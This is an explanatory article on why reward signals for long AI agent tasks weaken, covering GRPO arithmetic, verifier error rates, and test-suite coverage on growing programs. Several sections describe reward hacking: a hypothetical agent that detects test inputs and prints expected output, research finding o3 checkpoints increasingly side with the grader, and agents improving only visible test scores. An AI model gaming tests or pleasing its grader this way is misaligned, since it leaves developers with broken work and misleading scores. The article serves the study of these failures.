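# Reward signals for long agent tasks: why they weaken with task length, and how tests, judges and traces compare

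## What are the reward signals for an agent task, and what does it mean for one to track correctness?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or clicking through a site, and using the results to decide what to do next. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt gets a score, called the reward signal. Training then makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also use this kind of score to pick the best of several attempts and to grade agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.

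Short problems can be easy to score accurately. For a sum, you can compare the answer with the known one. But agents now work for hours, and their output, such as a rebuilt program or a research report, is much harder to check automatically. If work that merely looks finished gets a high score, training will produce more of it. So anyone who trains or grades agents needs to know how closely the score tracks real success, and whether it still does on long tasks.

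### One attempt, and how training uses it

Suppose a developer asks an agent to give a small bookkeeping program a command that exports all invoices to a spreadsheet. Over 60 steps, the agent reads the code, writes the command, breaks the date formatting at step 22, notices and fixes it at step 31, runs some tests and says that it has finished. This attempt, from the instruction to the final state of the files, is one episode. The trace (many papers say "trajectory") is the ordered record of the agent's messages, its actions and everything the tools returned during the episode.

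For most purposes, a step is one response from the model plus whatever the environment sends back. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes this in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the history so far, the action is the text the model writes next, and a reward model assigns a number to an action or a whole trace.

One widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a round of it into four steps:

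1. The model makes several independent attempts at the same task.
2. A program or another model gives each attempt a reward R.
3. The trainer compares each reward with the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation: A = (R − mean) / standard deviation. The result, A, is the attempt's "advantage".
4. An update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

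Suppose the agent attempts the export command eight times, and two attempts get a reward of 1 while six get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt with a reward of 1 gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each with a reward of 0 gets about −0.58. If all eight had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the round.

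*Dr. MAS* (2026) gives the same calculation for agent episodes that earn a single reward at the end. As *TRACE* (2026) describes it, training on outcomes assigns the same advantage to every action in the episode. Step 22, which broke the dates, therefore gets the same advantage as step 31, which repaired them. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment.

Only R enters this arithmetic, so whether the export command works can affect the result only through R. R comes from a verifier, which is the program or model (or combination of them) that produces the reward.

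### Tests, judges and traces

A test-based signal comes from programs that check the final state or output, regardless of how the agent produced it. For the export command, a test suite might create three invoices, run the command, and confirm that the file has three rows with the right amounts and that the older commands still work. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, scores only the final state of the agent's sandboxed computer, not the commands and reasoning that led to it. A major advantage of tests is that they run the code, but they cover only what somebody thought to check. If no test includes a customer whose name contains a comma, an export that breaks on commas will pass.

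A judge-based signal comes from a model's verdict on whether the whole episode succeeded. The judge might see the final code, the full trace, a few screenshots or only the agent's closing message. It could detect the comma problem without a test written for it, but it could also miss the problem or accept a false closing message. Judges are common where no program can check the answer. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, uses one because the answers are often lists or descriptions that can be partly right. The judge's scores vary a little from one reading to the next, so *Long-MDR* computes advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, which would turn small differences in score into large advantages.

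A trace-based signal rewards or penalises particular steps or behaviours in the record. The developer of the bookkeeping agent might add a little for running the tests before finishing, and subtract a lot for editing the test files. *Long-MDR* takes points off for repeated or nearly repeated searches, and for unsuccessful attempts that stop after very few tool calls.

A judge may read the entire trace, so judge-based and trace-based signals are distinguished by what they score. A model that reads all 60 steps and returns one verdict on whether the export command works is a judge. Anything that scores particular steps or behaviours, whether a model or a ten-line script, gives a trace-based signal. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a trace-based signal that resembles a judge's verdict, because its scoring model reads a coding agent's finished trace and returns a single number between 0 and 1. But that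 number is a weighted sum of scores on criteria for how the agent went about the work, and it can be used to rank two failed attempts by which one came closer to the faulty code.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) instead groups rewards by where the supervision comes from: fixed rules, models trained on preference data, and language models acting as judges. This grouping is reasonable for short answers, but for a 60-step episode it puts a model that grades step 22 in the same class as one that grades the finished feature, and the two can fail in quite different ways.

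Many verifiers combine more than one kind of signal. The reward in *Long-MDR* is max(0, a + b − p), where a is the judge's score, b is a bonus for completing the task and p is the sum of the behavioural penalties. If the agent makes more than one tool call in any round, the reward is zero, however good the answer. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, has a judge check, among other things, whether the tool results support the agent's claims. It replaces the judge with a rule-based score when a program can evaluate the task. On some *SWE-Marathon* tasks, the reward is the lower of two scores, one from tests and one from a model that operates the finished product. Taking the lower score prevents a strong score on one part from making up for a weak score on the other, which a sum would allow.

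### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward is one score for the end result. A process reward scores how the agent did the work, by step or by sub-goal. Tests and judges normally supply outcome rewards, and trace-based scores are mostly process rewards.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports both an outcome and a process score for every episode, using agents that operate a web browser. The outcome is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the points the agent earned on a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, divided by the points available, leaving out criteria that turned out not to apply. The two can differ when something in the environment blocks the agent. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the basket because the site requires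 a password it doesn't have gets full process credit and a "no" for outcome.

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) observes that episodes with the same outcome reward may differ in whether recorded evidence supports their intermediate work. For example, one attempt at the export command may reach working code through careful reading and a single clean edit, while another may get there through forty careless edits, the last of which happened to work.

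Correctness in an agent task depends on the outcome, such as whether the export command does what the developer asked for. A process reward tracks correctness only to the extent that good working habits correlate with good results, and that extent has to be measured.

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Measuring it requires a separate, more reliable assessment to compare with the verifier's results, usually careful human review or held-out tests, which the agent never sees. Suppose reviewers examine 100 episodes of the export task and find that the feature works in 40 of them. The verifier has already accepted or rejected each of the 100 episodes (if it gives scores between 0 and 1, a cut-off is needed first to turn them into accept or reject).

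| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature works | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Feature does not work | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The 12 accepted failures are false positives and the 4 rejected successes are false negatives. From these counts come the measures that most studies report:

- **False-positive rate**, the share of failures that the verifier accepts: 12/60 = 20%.
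- **False-negative rate**, the share of successes that it rejects: 4/40 = 10%.
- **True-positive rate**, also called recall, the share of successes that it accepts: 36/40 = 90%.
- **Precision**, the share of accepted episodes that really succeeded: 36/48 = 75%.
- **Youden's index J**, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate: 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.
- **Cohen's kappa**, agreement with the reviewers beyond what chance would give: 0.68.

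Kappa measures the improvement in agreement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement. The verifier and reviewers agree on 36 + 48 = 84 of the 100 episodes. If the verifier had accepted 48 episodes at random, they would have agreed on 0.40 × 0.48 + 0.60 × 0.52 = 50.4% of episodes on average. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.68.

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that flips a coin has a J of 0, and so does one that accepts everything, because it accepts every failure as well as every success. A verifier with a J below 0 accepts failures at a higher rate than successes, and in the model of training that Rad and colleagues analyse, such a verifier makes the agent worse over time.

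These measures behave differently when the task gets harder. If a more difficult feature works in only 10 of 100 episodes and the verifier's two error rates stay the same, the verifier accepts 9 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures. J stays at 0.70, but precision drops from 75% to 33% and kappa from 0.68 to 0.40. Simple agreement is an even worse guide, since a verifier that rejected every episode would agree with the reviewers 90% of the time.

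Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Precision and kappa depend on the success rate, so a drop in either between short and long tasks is weak evidence that the verifier has become worse. Rosset and colleagues measure their verifier by precision, recall and kappa against human labels, and figures like these are much easier to interpret alongside the share of episodes that truly succeeded.

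### What counts as a long task

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires. The survey distinguishes this property of the task from the amount of text a model can attend to at once. Researchers can't directly observe how many actions a task requires, so as a proxy they measure the steps an agent took, the tokens it used (the word fragments that models read and write), the lines of code in the solution, or the time a person would need.

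*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) measures the length of a trace by the number of iterations (steps) and its cost by the total number of tokens. That total includes the prompt at every iteration, and the software around the model (the harness, or scaffold) typically resends the accumulated history each time. If each of the 60 steps in the export episode adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the total comes to about 1.8 million. Twice as many steps would use about 7.3 million, four times as much. In the *SWE-Marathon* runs, only about 0.5% of all tokens were text that the models wrote. Token use also varies greatly with the harness. The median attempt by GPT-5.5 used 0.4 million tokens in one harness and 4.8 million in another.

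The number of lines a fix changes is a poor guide to how many steps an agent will need or how hard the task will be. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 episodes in which 19 coding agents tried to fix 500 real bugs in Python projects. One bug needed a one-line fix. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet fixed it with a single edit but took 37 steps, while an agent running GPT-4 took 36 steps, produced 28 syntax errors and failed. None of the 19 agents fixed any of twelve other bugs that needed changes of two to eight lines, though human annotators had estimated each at under an hour's work.

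The number of steps is also hard to interpret because it depends on both the task and the agent. In the same study, every agent took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded, by 14% to 112%. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same bug, the successful agents took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6 for the failing ones. Hard bugs lead to both longer episodes and more failures, which explains at least part of the first pattern. The environment's rules also affect episode length. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that failed episodes were longer than successful ones on three of its four task sets. They were shorter on the fourth, where a round ends as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool.

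Human working time avoids some of this because it doesn't depend on the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known use of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The figure describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The estimates are imprecise, since people new to a task probably need longer than an expert who already knows the code.

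*SWE-Marathon* shows how large tasks have become by several of these measures. It sets time limits of 2 to 10 hours and estimates that a human expert would need 40 to 400 hours per task. Attempts average 27.2 million tokens, but a few very large ones raise that figure. The median is 7.6 million and the largest is 877 million. The 60-step export command, at 1.8 million tokens, is small by comparison.

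## Why does a longer task weaken a reward, whichever signal supplies it?

Successes can become so rare on long tasks that a reward stops being useful, even if the verifier never makes a mistake. Any mistakes it does make do more harm when successes are rare, and training can make those mistakes more common.

If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95 and can't recover from an error, an episode succeeds only when every step is right. The probability of success over n steps is 0.95ⁿ, or 60% for 10 steps, 7.7% for 50 and 0.6% for 100.

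### How well the example matches real agents

Real agents recover from errors, as the bookkeeping agent did with its date formatting. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, lists error recovery among the ordinary kinds of agent action. Suppose the agent still breaks a working program with probability 0.05 at each step, but repairs a broken one with probability 0.20. Breakages and repairs then balance when the program works 80% of the time (0.20 / 0.25), so the agent succeeds about 80% of the time at both 50 and 100 steps. Errors add up with length only when the agent fails to notice them or can't undo them.

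Steps aren't independent either, which can make success on a long task even rarer than in the example. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school maths problems so that each one needed the previous answer. A small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.8% of single problems. With independent errors, it would have solved 57% of three-problem chains and 39% of five-problem chains, but it solved only 20% and 3.6%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the gap to skills that only matter in a chain, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

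Success can therefore fall faster or slower with length than 0.95ⁿ. On OpenAI's own research tasks, it fell by only about a quarter when the human working time doubled. The example's 10, 50 and 100 steps are best treated as labels for success rates of 60%, 7.7% and 0.6%. Most of the arithmetic below depends only on the success rate, so it applies to any task long or hard enough to lower an agent's success to that rate.

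### Too few successes to learn from

An agent trained by GRPO learns only from groups of attempts whose rewards differ. With a perfect verifier and 16 attempts per group, almost every group contains both successes and failures at 10 steps. At 50 steps, each attempt has a 7.7% chance of success, so the chance that all 16 fail is (1 − 0.077)¹⁶, or 28%. At 100 steps that chance is 91%, so about nine-tenths of the computing goes into groups that leave the model unchanged.

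The 28% is too low if the tasks vary in difficulty. An average success rate of 7.7% could come from an agent that solves a tenth of the tasks 77% of the time and never solves the rest. In that case, about 90% of groups would contain no success.

Even groups with a success or two give a weak signal. Training estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise the success rate fastest. Motwani and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of the estimate, and prove that it is proportional to N × s, where N is the number of attempts and s is the probability of success. A simplified derivation goes as follows:

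1. Each attempt contributes (R − s) × g to the estimate. R is the reward, 1 or 0, and g is the direction that would make the actions in that attempt more likely.
2. The average of these contributions is the true gradient of s. By the rules of calculus this equals s times the gradient of log s, so the signal shrinks in proportion to s and its square in proportion to s².
3. A success has probability s and contributes a term of size about 1 − s. A failure has probability 1 − s and contributes a term of size about s. The average squared size is s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s², which simplifies to s(1 − s). When successes are rare, this is close to s.
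4. Averaging over N attempts divides the variance by N. The ratio is therefore about s² / (s/N), or N × s.

Going from 50 steps to 100 divides s by 13, so the trainer needs 13 times as many attempts to keep the same ratio. The improvement from a single update depends on s², so it would also shrink, by a factor of about 169, even if the estimate had no noise. The proof gives each position in the chain its own parameters. Real networks don't, so these exact factors won't apply to them.

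The experiments in *H1* suggest that the problem is real, though. The reward depended only on whether the final number was correct, so verifier errors were unlikely. When Motwani and colleagues trained the model directly on five-problem chains, its success rate on such chains fell from 3.6% to 1.5%. When they used the same kind of reward but started with single problems and lengthened the chains in stages, the rate reached 9.8%.

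It takes even more attempts to learn the value of one particular action. Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, analyses a chain just like the one in the example, where one wrong step is fatal. Getting the first step right raises the chance of success only slightly, from 0.95ⁿ to 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, and a pass-or-fail result at the end is a very noisy way to detect such a small change. Li's result implies that the signal equals the noise after this many attempts:

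(1 − P) / ((1 − p)² × P)

Here p is the chance of getting the step right and P is the chance of getting all the remaining steps right. For the first step of the example, this gives about 235 attempts at 10 steps, 4,500 at 50 and 64,000 at 100. Restarting many times from just after the step doesn't avoid the need for so many attempts, because each restarted attempt still has to get all the remaining steps right. Wrong steps are much easier to learn about, since they always end in a reward of zero.

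### More actions, more noise

Length can also add noise. The usual gradient estimate adds up one direction for each action in an episode, each multiplied by the same final reward. If those directions are roughly uncorrelated, their variances add up, so 100 actions produce about ten times the variance of 10. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, compare the sum to a random walk. They link its variance to a common training failure in which a model improves for hundreds of updates, then the gradient suddenly surges and performance collapses.

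Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, state the assumptions behind this linear growth. The final reward must be only weakly correlated with any single action, and the directions that different actions contribute must be approximately uncorrelated. Zhang objects that no universal multiplier depends on length alone, because the variance also depends on how the actions' contributions vary together, on the baseline that the trainer subtracts from the reward, and on which episodes the agent produces. (Elsewhere, the same survey puts the signal-to-noise ratio per action at roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns. Given the objection, that is a rule of thumb at most.)

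The running example supports Zhang's objection. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is s(1 − s), which is 0.24 at 10 steps, 0.071 at 50 and 0.006 at 100. Multiplying by the number of actions gives relative noise levels of 2.4, 3.6 and 0.6. The noise in the raw gradient estimate falls between 50 and 100 steps because almost every reward is zero. Training still gets harder because the signal falls much faster than the noise.

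The baseline causes a further problem. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline for every action, which works well if that average is a good guess at the chance of success when the agent acts. In the example's 100-step episode, that chance is 0.6% at the start, 60% after 90 correct steps, and zero after an error. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the extra variance grows with the square of the gap between the baseline used and the best possible one. In its experiment with search agents, the gap between the fixed baseline and the actual chance of success could become much larger when the agents had more turns. With a baseline that changes from token to token, Li and colleagues matched the performance of groups of 32 attempts using groups of only 4.

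Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of length with Sudoku puzzles that had 5, 10 or 15 blank cells. The agent could fill at most one cell per turn and got a reward only for a finished puzzle, which a program can check exactly. They compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which makes random changes to the whole model, runs an episode with each changed version, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. The noise in evolution strategies has no separate term for each action, so the method should do better relative to GRPO on longer tasks.

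| Blank cells | Before training | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.5% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 31.3% | 67.7% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 40.6% | 53.1% |

The results at 15 cells fit the prediction, but they are modest evidence for it. Each test set had 32 puzzles, so the gap at 15 cells amounts to four puzzles. Puzzles with more blanks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to noise. And GRPO still roughly quadrupled the success rate at 15 cells. PPO, an older method that trains a second model to estimate the chance of success partway through, did best at 5 cells but fell to zero at 15. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the second model, which failed to learn reliable estimates from such rare rewards.

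### The same error rates, but more of the rewards are wrong

Now give the example a good but imperfect verifier, which accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures at every length. Its J is 0.85 throughout. Out of 1,000 episodes at each length, it would reward the following:

| Steps | Successes | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewarded episodes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
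| 10 | 599 | 539 | 20 | 96% |
| 50 | 77 | 69 | 46 | 60% |
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 50 | 10% |

The verifier's error rates are the same at 100 steps as at 10, but at 100 steps the 5% of failures it wrongly rewards far outnumber the successes. If a developer trained a new model to imitate the rewarded episodes, most of the training examples would be failures. A benchmark with this verifier would report a success rate of 5.5%, about nine times the true rate.

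As a task gets longer, the verifier must be much stricter to keep 90% of rewarded episodes correct. A verifier that accepts 90% of successes can accept up to 15% of failures at 10 steps, but only 0.8% at 50 steps and 0.06%, or about one in 1,700, at 100 steps. Even measuring a rate that low would require carefully reviewing many thousands of failed episodes.

False positives can also hide the shortage of successes. At 100 steps, a perfect verifier rewards at least one attempt in only 9% of groups of 16, so the developer can see that something is wrong. The imperfect verifier does so in 60% of groups, which makes the run look healthier to anyone watching only the rewards. But about half of all groups contain at least one reward and no successes, and in those groups the model updates towards failed attempts that the verifier accepted.

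This effect is larger when the success rate is lower. At OpenAI's estimated success rates of 46% and 35%, 94% and 91% of the same verifier's rewards would be correct, so rewards for the longer tasks would be only slightly less reliable. The effect becomes severe when agents succeed a few percent of the time or less, as may well happen at the start of training on a new and difficult kind of task.

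### What training does with random mistakes

Training does not necessarily make the agent worse when only 10% of rewarded episodes are correct, because GRPO compares attempts with one another. In the example, a success has a 90% chance of a reward and a failure only a 5% chance, so over many groups training favors successes on average.

Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation. Let p be the probability that the model produces a bad attempt. The derivation has three parts:

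1. The average reward is q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
2. By GRPO's formula, a good attempt then has an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ and a bad one (FPR − q)/σ. The difference between them is (TPR − FPR)/σ, or J/σ.
3. Each update moves probability from bad attempts to good ones in proportion to this difference, multiplied by p(1 − p) twice. One factor appears because the model has to produce both kinds of attempt for the comparison to work. The other appears because probabilities close to 0 or 1 respond little to a change in the parameters.

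Together these give the rate at which bad attempts become more or less common:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

The learning rate η sets the size of each update. Everything on the right other than J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction. When J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the agent improves. When J is 0, p does not change systematically, and when J is below 0, p rises towards 1. If the agent never succeeds at the start, p is exactly 1 and stays there regardless of the verifier.

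Rad and colleagues find that as long as J is positive, mistakes slow training down but don't change where it ends. On long tasks, though, training can start very slowly. With the example's verifier, the equation gives an initial speed about 7 times lower at 50 steps than at 10, and more than 700 times lower at 100. The verifier's mistakes cause some of that slowdown, and their effect grows with task length. Compared with a perfect verifier, the imperfect one slows the start of training by a factor of 1.2 at 10 steps, 1.4 at 50 and 3.5 at 100, though its error rates stay the same. False positives raise σ, and the effect is largest when true successes are scarce. The equation describes an average over very large groups, so real groups of 8 or 16 add random fluctuations to these figures.

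To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python programming problems with 8 attempts per group. They ran each program against its tests, then randomly and independently flipped verdicts at set false-positive and false-negative rates. They trained for 1,410 updates, repeated every setting five times, and measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved at the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

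| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The experiment shows a clear change of direction around J = 0, and a J of only −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. It supports "rate, not fate" less strongly, because the noisy runs ended well below the clean one. 1,410 updates are too few to tell whether they would have caught up, which Rad and colleagues leave open.

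In the two settings with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and the equation may explain why. At a success rate of 12.8%, σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so training should start more than twice as slowly in the second setting. The theory predicts the reverse late in training, when the agent nearly always succeeds and false negatives become the main source of noise. Agents on long tasks are usually far from that stage, so false positives are the greater concern for them.

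### When a shortcut passes more often than honest work

Random flips do less harm than consistent errors, because they don't favor one wrong approach over another. Real verifiers tend to make the same mistake every time, like the test suite with no commas in its customer names, and an agent can learn to rely on that mistake.

Suppose honest, correct work on the export command passes 90% of the time, because the tests reject some valid ways of formatting the file. The agent can also take a shortcut by writing code that recognises the test invoices and prints the expected output. The shortcut passes 98% of the time, even though the feature doesn't work. Ordinary failures pass 5% of the time.

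Longer episodes might give the agent more chances to find such a shortcut. If the chance is 0.1% at each step and the agent takes any shortcut it finds, then about 1% of 10-step episodes use one, 4.9% of 50-step episodes and 9.5% of 100-step episodes. (The 0.1% is invented, and the rate in real tasks could be far higher or lower.) Over the same lengths, honest successes fall from 60% to 7.7% to 0.6%, so the ratio of honest successes to shortcuts goes from 60 to 1 at 10 steps to 1 to 16 at 100 steps. J falls only from 0.83 to 0.80 to 0.76, because most failures at every length are still ordinary ones, which the verifier is good at rejecting.

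At first, training makes both honest work and the shortcut more common, since both earn far more than the average attempt. As ordinary failures disappear, the shortcut makes up a growing share of the remaining failures, so the false-positive rate climbs from around 10% towards 98%. J reaches zero when shortcuts are about 91% of all failures. Once only honest work and the shortcut are left, J is 0.90 − 0.98 = −0.08, and the equation predicts that honest work will disappear. This can happen even if J measures as high as 0.8 when training begins, and how long it takes depends on how common the shortcut was at that point.

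Rad and colleagues allow for several kinds of correct and incorrect attempt, which they call modes. To treat a group of modes as a single good or bad option, they assume "block symmetry", meaning that every incorrect mode has the same expected advantage and so, in effect, that the verifier accepts them all equally often. Under that assumption, a positive J makes the incorrect modes shrink together and become more equal in size. A shortcut that passes more often than the other incorrect modes violates the assumption, and it can grow while they shrink. Their experiment couldn't reveal this because it flipped verdicts regardless of how a program had failed.

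Rad and colleagues acknowledge that supervision from AI models can introduce systematic bias as well as random noise, and that a verifier's error rates may drift as the agent changes. The equation gives the direction of learning at a particular moment, so it remains valid if someone keeps measuring J. They also analyse a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When J is negative, the penalty stops training before the agent fails completely, but the agent still ends up worse than it started.

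They introduce their model with a more general rule from evolutionary biology, which handles the shortcut correctly. Each type of behaviour becomes more common if it gets a higher reward than the current average and less common if it gets a lower one. For the export command, we therefore need the pass rate of each kind of attempt, which an average over all failures hides.

### Training that favours pleasing the grader

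The shortcut above works on a single task, but a model could also learn a general strategy of predicting what the grader will accept and producing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves exactly like one that is trying to do the task well, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained the model further on artificial documents that describe the grader's preferences. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why this isn't enough by itself. If the documents describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and the model starts to use them, it may have concluded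 that users like them too. So the documents must also describe users or developers who want something different, which forces the model to choose.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards pleasing its grader, but it comes from a single run. The researchers also created the conflict on purpose, so we can't infer from the result how often a model would face such a choice in ordinary work.

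*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average level of a trait changes under selection. A trait spreads if the episodes that show it tend to earn higher rewards, even if the trait didn't cause those rewards. In a simulation with a small artificial policy trained by GRPO, traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and rarer if they correlated negatively. Traits that don't help with the task may spread more easily in long episodes, because a single reward at the end reinforces every habit the agent showed along the way.

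*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking beats habits that earn rewards without any reasoning about the grader. It hypothesizes that more diverse training favours reward-seeking, because guessing what the grader will reward can work in every environment, while a trick suited to one environment works only there. In the model, if training is diverse enough, reward-seeking can take over even when it is very rare at the start. Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) similarly predict in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

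These predictions come from simplified models, and neither those models nor the o3 experiment tested the effect of episode length. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval does no harm if the grader accepts only correct work, so the danger on long tasks depends on how much incorrect work the grader accepts. For test suites, researchers have now measured how that amount changes as tasks grow.

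## How far can test suites be trusted as tasks grow?

The larger a program is, the more its tests have to check. Suppose the bookkeeping program has a suite with one test for each feature. Those tests could all pass even if some features fail in combination. For example, the export command and the currency setting may each work alone, yet exporting an invoice in euros crashes. A program with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could fail this way.

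| Features | Tests | Pairs | Share of features and pairs with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 2% |

If each pair of features has an independent 0.1% chance of hiding a bug, a program with 10 features that passes all its single-feature tests will still have at least one broken pair 4% of the time. With 100 features, that rises to 99%, even though the tests for each feature are just as good.

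This is close to a worst case, because most features in a well-organised program don't interact. If each feature interacts with only four others, 10 features have 20 interacting pairs and 100 features have 200, and the suite covers a third of those pairs at both sizes. A single test can also exercise several features at once. How quickly coverage falls as a program grows therefore depends on how much its features interact and how people write the tests.

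### The gap between visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 30 programming tasks. Their reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines, for a parser for the JSON data format, to about 110,000, for an operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite that it can run as it works. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, and a held-out suite tests the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test might need all three in one query. The specification warns that users will combine features, and the reference solution passes both suites.

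The measure is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. One database passed 100% of its visible tests and 35% of its held-out tests, a gap of 65 points. Its code for grouping rows worked on its own but couldn't find columns from a joined table.

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with three coding tools (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) and a range of models. An outer loop repeatedly asked the agent to improve its program, and two of the loop's three versions used the visible score to choose which program to build on or keep. Visible scores ended near 100% almost everywhere. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference solution's lines of code (the abstract gives 28). At that rate, the gap grows by about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The largest gap was 21 points among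 tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000.

The trend is real, but program size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small programs have awkward interactions between their parts, while some large ones divide neatly. The 27 points are also for the worst runs, although the average gap grew with size too.

Near-perfect scores on visible tests also make training harder, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every program in a group passes, even if only one program works in actual use.

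More steps can widen the gap even when the task stays the same size. In an earlier experiment by the same group, agents spent up to 100 steps speeding up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured each program's speed alone, and the real score measured its speed as part of training a whole model. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The agents probably made the easy real gains early, then increasingly found changes that improved only the visible score.

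### Larger programs or thinner tests?

The visible test suites in *SpecBench* are about the same size regardless of program size, so the largest programs have far fewer tests per line of code.

| Reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
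| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The JSON parser has one visible test for every 33 lines, and the operating system kernel has one for about every 3,000. Fitting a line to program size is therefore almost the same as fitting one to the number of lines per test, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suites and left the held-out suites unchanged. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so thin coverage explains most of the gap there. On the C compiler task the gap rose by 25 points, as the agent struggled with a larger set of conflicting demands. On several other tasks it barely changed. More tests seem to help when the agent could have built the right thing but the original tests didn't require it, and seem to do little when it couldn't.

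They also scored a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its development relied on a public suite of more than 900 test programs, about twenty times the 46 visible tests in the benchmark's own compiler task. It passed 97.8% of those visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, while the median gap for unsupervised agents on the same task was 55 points. The comparison favors the supervised compiler, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the public suite used to develop it. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which its development had not tested for because the public suite contains only valid ones.

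The evidence indicates that a suite of about 60 single-feature tests is a decent guide to whether a 5,000-line program works, but can be a very poor one for a 50,000-line program. A suite that grew with the program might do much better. If many of the features interact, though, the suite would probably have to grow faster than the program, because the number of pairs of features grows faster than the number of features.

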